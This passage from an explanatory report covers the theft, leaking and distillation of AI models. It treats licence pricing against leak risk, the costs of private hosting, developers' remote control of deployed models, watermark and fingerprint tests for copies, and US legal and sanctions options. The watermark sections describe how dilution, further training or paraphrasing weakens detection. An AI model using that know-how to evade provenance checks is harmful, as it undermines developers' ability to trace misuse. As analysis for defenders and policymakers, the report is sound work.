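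Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, within four weeks and completed another funding round in June, according to a timeline from Mistral AI. Fortune (2025) reported the following March that Mistral's revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, though Mensch didn't say from what starting point. This growth suggests that a fast-moving company can survive losing an old model, although losing its newest one would have been more serious. The growth doesn't prove that the leak was harmless, because nobody knows how many customers used miqu instead of paying.

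No later leak of a major language model by a licensee appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that licensees have become more careful, because a company that discovered a leak would have good reasons to keep it quiet.

### How much should a licence cost?

A developer can treat the risk of a leak as a cost and include it in the fee. If n licensees each have a yearly chance q of leaking the weights, and a leak would cost the developer D, the fee that covers the expected loss is

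F = D × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) ÷ n

If 50 independent licensees each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39.5%. If a leak would cost the developer $2 billion, the expected annual loss is $790 million, and each licensee would have to pay about $15.8 million a year to cover it.

| Licensees | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one leak | Break-even fee |
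|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | $19.1 million |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | $15.8 million |
| 200 | 1% | 86.6% | $8.7 million |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | $2.0 million |

The fee falls as the number of licensees rises because the weights can become public only once. The first licensee adds $20 million to the expected loss, while the fiftieth adds $12.2 million, since there is already a 39% chance that one of the other 49 has leaked the model. Once a leak is likely, developers therefore have more incentive to sell each extra licence, even though it makes a leak more likely still.

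In this example, sealed machines that cut each licensee's risk from 1% to 0.1% would lower the break-even fee by nearly $14 million a year, enough to pay for a great deal of special hardware. But sealed machines from one supplier share the same chips and software, so a single flaw could expose all 50. Licensing an older model also lowers the fee. If a leak of last year's model would cost $1 billion, the fee for 50 ordinary licensees halves to $7.9 million. This may be one reason that Google Cloud's sealed version runs Gemini 2.5 Flash.

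All of these inputs are guesses, including the 1%. Calculating a leak rate from the two known leaks would also require the number of licensees who kept the files safe. The formula counts only the developer's loss. If criminals used a leaked model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear most of the loss, and none of the licence fees in the table would go to them.

### What buyers get for their money

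Running a model privately can be cheap or surprisingly expensive. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, rented Nvidia H100 chips and measured what it cost to run three open-weight models at different levels of demand. The calculation is simple:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At one request a second, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version wrote about 255 tokens a second on a chip that cost $6.98 an hour, so a million tokens cost $7.60. With more requests, the chip could process many together:

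| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 |
| 10 | $0.79 |
| 25 | $0.37 |
| 100 | $0.31 |

Across the three models, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25. The highest cost was for Mixtral, which needed two chips, when it served one request a second. That is slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. At five requests a second, Mixtral's cost fell to $3.16.

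The lowest costs came with long waits. When Patil sent Llama 200 requests a second, the slowest 1% of requests took more than seven seconds to return the first word. Patil left out the discounts that API providers offer for batches and repeated text, and counted only chip rental, so a company that needed extra engineers would pay more. But Patil also switched off a common method of reusing repeated text that would have made private hosting cheaper.

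The same arithmetic applies to a sealed server. Suppose the machine and its licence cost $500,000 a year and it can write 5,000 tokens a second. A million tokens would cost $3.17 at full use and $63 at 5% of full use, which is about three times the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. The server would have to be busy about 16% of the time to match the list price. A large bank might easily manage this, but an office that asks AI occasional questions from nine to five probably would not.

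The law or their own rules prevent many buyers from using an API, so for them the relevant comparison is with the open-weight model they would otherwise choose. Сизов suggests this is another reason for Anthropic to put Claude in customers' buildings, since it reaches companies that have been turning to open models they can run themselves.

Unlike sealed machines, plain files also let the buyer keep using the model after the developer stops supporting it. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on OpenAI's service will lose their models in January, while a company with its own copy of Llama can run it as long as the hardware lasts.

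### What happens when many companies host the same model?

Once weights are public, the developer competes with hosts that paid nothing to train them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this market in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* through AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes each request to one of many hosts. At the end of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

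Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models. They differed much more in speed, in how long a text they accepted and in how they handled errors. The share of requests answered slowly ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. A few hosts returned an empty reply marked as a success, so the customer's software could not detect that the request had failed.

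Customers can profit from these differences. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, cost 4,577 yuan through hosts chosen by AI Ping, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at Alibaba's official prices. For one DeepSeek model, average speed was about 90% higher through AI Ping than through DeepSeek itself. The researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping and did not check whether the answers were equally good, but the price difference alone gives customers a reason to leave the official service.

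In the Qwen example, Alibaba would lose the whole 7,355 yuan, not just the 2,778 that the customers saved, unless it owned one of the chosen hosts or its licence required a royalty. Its reputation could also suffer. Li and colleagues note that a host may compress a model, fine-tune it or add its own safety filters while still selling it under the original name. A customer who gets a poor answer may blame the developer.

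A paid licence can limit the number of hosts, set minimum standards and give the developer a share of the revenue. A developer that hosts through two or three large cloud companies has far fewer hosts to supervise than one that has published its weights.

### Who can still see, change or stop the model?

| Arrangement | Can the developer see how people use it? | Can it change the safeguards? | Can it stop the use? | What remains with others? |
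|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | only what the partner reports | yes, through the partner | yes, through the partner | saved answers |
| Sealed, connected | very little | yes, with software updates | yes, soon after cutting the connection | saved answers and locked weights |
| Sealed, offline | no | only when the machine reconnects | not remotely | saved answers and locked weights |
| Plain files | only if the contract requires reports | no | only through the buyer or a court | working weights |
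| Public download | no | no | no | working weights, in any number of copies |

Amazon says model providers cannot see what customers do with on-site Claude. Anthropic may not know who the users are, because a customer can share one installation with a "trusted community", such as the agencies in a national AI programme. Anthropic seems to have given up the kind of oversight that its 30-day data rule provided elsewhere in order to make these sales.

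A sealed model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, since the customer can't retrain the weights. Filters are a less certain safeguard. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that on-site Gemini includes tools that let companies detect harmful content and enforce their policies, but these help only if the customer wants to use them.

Google's 30-minute rule presumably lets the company stop a connected machine quickly by refusing the check that keeps the model running. Under the same rule, a hospital whose internet connection fails loses its model after half an hour. The rule also limits the independence governments hope to gain by having AI on their own soil. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic disabled it worldwide. A foreign ministry with a connected machine on site might be no better protected from such a decision than an API customer.

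An offline machine removes that worry for the buyer, but the developer loses remote control of the model. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a version whose weights the customer cannot extract and which is erased if the server loses power. The server has to reconnect to receive a new version of the model. Until then, Google cannot fix a weakness in the model or switch it off, unless the software has a built-in expiry date.

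Once weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone adopt it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was still among the most heavily used models on AI Ping months after Alibaba released its successors.

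## What can a developer do once a copy exists?

By the time a developer finds its weights on a public website, or finds a rival model that behaves suspiciously like its own, it is too late to prevent the copying. The developer can still try to prove where the copy came from, sue whoever is responsible or ask a government to punish them. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because two companies that train on similar data may end up with similar models.

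### How a watermark can reveal a student

A language model normally uses a random number to choose among several good words. A watermarking system instead calculates that number from a secret key and the last few words. The text looks ordinary to readers, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch copiers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can't identify which customer received a text. It also works poorly on short passages and on code, where often only one word is right. The weakness on code is serious because coding is one of the abilities copiers most often seek in Claude.

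A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the teacher's marked word choices along with its skills, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) tests for it by feeding the teacher's text into the student and checking whether the student's predictions favour the same words as the watermark key. The test requires the student's weights, which many Chinese developers publish.

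Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, developed a test for suspects that an investigator can reach only through an API. For a model suspected of copying mathematical skills, it works as follows:

1. The investigator sends the suspect 1,900 problems and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer.
2. The teacher answers 512 different problems using its real key, then again using each of 999 decoy keys that the developer has never used for customers.
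3. A small separate model, the probe, reads each set of answers. The investigator calculates the set's gradient, a list of the small changes to the probe's weights that would make it more likely to write those answers.
4. Much of every gradient reflects mathematics and ordinary language. The investigator estimates this shared part from the answers of 43 unrelated models and removes it.
5. The investigator compares what is left of the suspect's gradient with what is left for each key. If the suspect learned from watermarked answers, the real key should match it unusually well.

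The strength of the evidence is

p = (1 + b) ÷ (M + 1)

where M is the number of decoys and b is the number that match the suspect at least as well as the real key does. If none of the 999 decoys does, p is 0.001. If 20 do, it is 0.021. An innocent model has no reason to prefer the real key, so a result of 0.001 should occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on the answers of one watermarked teacher model. The table shows how many they detected at a significance threshold of 0.001, compared with an earlier test that counts marked words.

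| Preceding tokens the watermark uses | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

If a developer with a three-token watermark tested 200 models, 20 of them copies, it would catch about nine of the copies and probably accuse no innocent company. A match at this level is strong evidence of copying, but the test would miss about 11 copies, so the lack of a match does little to clear a model.

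However, the promised error rate is an average over all the keys a developer might have picked. When Chang and colleagues set it at 5%, the typical key wrongly flagged unrelated models 4.3% of the time, but the worst key did so 26.2% of the time, or for about 47 of the 180 models. Anyone planning to use such a test in court should first try their own key on models that can't be copies.

### What weakens the evidence

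Diluting the watermarked text weakens the signal. With three preceding tokens, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of a student's training examples carried the watermark, but caught more than 90% of students when 75% did. Further supervised training on clean reasoning data nearly erased the signal from the students' answers, while reinforcement learning weakened it much less. The investigator also has to guess the right subject, because students that had copied mathematics showed almost no signal when asked about code.

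Rewriting the teacher's answers before training can hide the signal too. But *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that its own watermark became easier to detect after another program paraphrased the text. That watermark depends on associations between ideas rather than on word choices, so a paraphrase can preserve it.

Access to the student's weights helps a lot. A test that used the weights still caught between 82% and 97% of students after the extra training on reasoning data, at a 1% error rate. Chang and colleagues treat this as an ideal case, because the investigator needs the exact text the copier trained on. A developer that keeps logs might have much of that text, since its own model wrote the answers.

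A smaller experiment suggests that covert copies may be harder to trace than licensed ones. *How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes a signature hidden in the teacher's token probabilities. The test found the signature in a student trained on those probabilities. Covert copiers usually have only text to train on, and the result for a student trained that way fell short of the paper's threshold.

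All these students were small. The largest in the Meta study had 8.2 billion parameters, and each trained on only 1,900 examples. A large laboratory would mix the teacher's answers with far more data from elsewhere, which might hide those answers.

Even a clear watermark match shows only that a model learned from Claude's text. Its maker might have used a collection that someone else had published. A developer therefore also needs account records that can show who collected the answers, such as the network addresses and shared payment methods that Anthropic used to trace the February campaigns.

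### Tracing a leaked file

A developer that licenses weights can hide a different set of fingerprints in each licensee's copy. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) made each fingerprint from an ordinary-looking prompt and a sensible but uncommon reply. They trained the model to give that reply, mixing in ordinary text to protect its other skills. If a leaked model gives the replies from one licensee's set, the developer knows which copy it came from.

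The chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ k)²)

where M is the number of fingerprints the developer tests, k is the number of uncommon replies from which it picked each one at random, and m is the number of matches it must exceed before making a claim. With 100 fingerprints, three possible replies for each and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance is below one in a million.

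Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without noticeably harming its performance. Developers need many fingerprints because using one as proof can reveal it, and other hosts can then block that prompt. Licensees who compare their copies might also work out which replies to suppress, but having more fingerprints makes this harder.

A thief might distil the stolen model instead of using it directly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this with a watermark built into the weights, and found that the watermark carried over to a student model trained on text from 40,000 prompts. The test also falsely flagged students of an unmarked model slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time.

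A fingerprint identifies the copy but not the person who took it. An employee may have posted the file, or a hacker may have stolen it from the licensee. A careful licence would make the licensee responsible in either case.

### Which legal claims fit?

US law offers four main claims, none of them written with distillation in mind.

| Claim | What the developer must show | Does it reach distillation? | Does it reach leaked weights? |
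|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | someone broke terms they had accepted and caused a loss | yes, if the copier accepted the terms | yes, against the licensee |
| Trade secrets | someone improperly obtained, disclosed or used valuable information that its owner took care to keep secret | probably not for ordinary answers | yes, against whoever stole or leaked them |
| Computer fraud | someone entered a computer system, or part of one, without permission | possibly, if the copier evaded a ban | yes, against an intruder |
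| Copyright | someone copied original human expression | very unlikely | unsettled |

The developer's simplest claim is breach of contract, because distillation often breaks its terms. No court appears to have set a leading precedent on terms that ban distillation, so a developer can't be sure how a judge would calculate its loss. A contract also generally binds only those who agreed to it. A laboratory that buys a model's answers from a reseller may never have accepted the developer's terms, and a stranger who downloads leaked weights hasn't accepted them either.

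Trade secret law is a poor fit for distillation because a model's ordinary answers are hardly secret. Sokhansanj, in an analysis published by the Institute for Law & AI, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed. The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company sue over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from its website. But that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, and distillation involves neither.

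Maldonado adds in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that the developer would struggle to prove which of the student's abilities came from its model's answers. The developer would have a better case over stolen weights, because closed developers guard them carefully. But once leaked weights spread online, they may no longer count as a secret. The developer could still sue the person who leaked them, but would have a weaker claim against people who found them later.

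Sokhansanj thinks a developer has a more promising claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the copier lied about their identity. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who have permission to access information don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who opens an account with truthful details and secretly uses it to train a student model is probably in that position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, by contrast, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get past the login on a public website.

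A copier who returns under a false name after a ban looks more like the defendants in *Cuomo*, although those defendants obtained protected records, while a copier gets answers that the developer sells to almost anyone. The same reasoning limits claims over leaks. A hacker who steals weights clearly lacks permission, but a licensee's employee who was allowed to open the file and then posted it may not have broken this law. The developer would do better to rely on the contract and trade secret law.

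Copyright offers the least help against distillation. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where a court confirmed that copyright requires a human author. Even for human authors, copyright doesn't protect facts, methods or ways of operating, and a student model copies the teacher's behaviour and may never repeat its sentences.

Leaked weights are exact copies, so copying would be easy to prove. The developer would find it harder to convince a court that numbers produced by an automatic training process have a human author. Copyright more clearly covers code supplied with the weights.

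### Why the arrangement matters in court

A signed licence gives the developer terms it can enforce by suing a known company. It can also require that company to allow audits, report any leak quickly and pay a fixed sum for it. Anonymous API customers accept terms too, but the developer can do little to enforce them against someone who signed up under a false identity.

The difference affects L, the copier's expected legal cost. Suppose a licence sets a $100 million payment for a leak, and the developer has a 60% chance of tracing the leak to the licensee and then an 80% chance of collecting. L is then $48 million for the licensee. If the developer has only a 20% chance of identifying a copier behind false accounts abroad, and then a 2% chance of collecting the same sum, L is $400,000, which is less than the smallest token bill in the earlier worked example.

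A licence can also reduce the fee the developer needs to charge. In the earlier example with 50 licensees, the break-even fee was $15.8 million. If the developer could always recover $500 million of its $2 billion loss from the licensee responsible, the fee would fall to $11.8 million. A start-up couldn't pay $500 million, so the developer might require insurance or license only to large companies.

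Verifying API customers has some of the same benefits. A developer also has a stronger computer fraud claim against a copier who lies to pass an identity check or returns after a ban. To preserve this claim, the developer should send clear notices when it bans someone and keep records of how they returned.

None of this guarantees a result abroad. Maldonado notes that US prosecutors often can't enforce criminal law against people in China, even those they can identify. A licence with a foreign company can require arbitration, and arbitration awards are often easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, but the developer still has to find assets to collect from. Chinese authorities seem unlikely to help. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US accusations had no factual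 or legal basis.

### Bills and sanctions

Because private lawsuits may not reach foreign copiers, some members of Congress want the government to act. The most prominent proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, covers only closed models owned by Americans, so it would not protect a company that publishes its weights. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign companies are extracting American models' abilities and publish a list of attackers. The government could then freeze those companies' US assets or add them to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

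The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill had evidently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

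The government already has some of the powers the bill describes. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, explains that officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Meeting that standard is much easier than proving theft in court.

IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, under which the president must impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious trade secret theft. The government first used this law in February 2026. IAPS acknowledges that treating a large collection of model answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation, so these sanctions would have the same legal weakness as a private lawsuit.

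The US government has also held back for political reasons. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had delayed to avoid friction with Beijing. In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The department cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips, not distillation. As of late November, the US government appears not to have sanctioned any company specifically for distillation.

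Sanctions might not stop the copying. Maldonado warns that laboratories with state support could accept them and keep copying, and Sokhansanj thinks they would work better as punishment than as prevention. Limits on chips may do more, since a copier needs computing power to train a student model.

### Would broad rules catch ordinary distillation?

Lambert objects that broad rules against distillation would also restrict ordinary uses of it, such as training small open models. Even the White House accepts part of this argument. Sokhansanj quotes its science adviser, Kratsios, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating such models.

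何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports similar concerns that the bill H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on whether someone broke a developer's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private firm could in effect decide what leads to federal sanctions. Maldonado adds that a badly drafted law could make it a crime for academics to test and compare models.

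The critics in 何's article propose a narrower definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would cover the campaigns Anthropic described but not a researcher who openly uses a few thousand answers. It would also focus the bill more on deception, which Sokhansanj considers the strongest legal ground. It might not cover a verified customer who distils in secret, but the developer could sue that customer for breach of contract.

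The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, because it might otherwise repeat developers' accusations without checking them. The inconsistent dates in the agencies' September advisory suggest this demand is reasonable. A wrongly listed company could lose customers and suppliers long before it cleared its name.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-model developers depend on.
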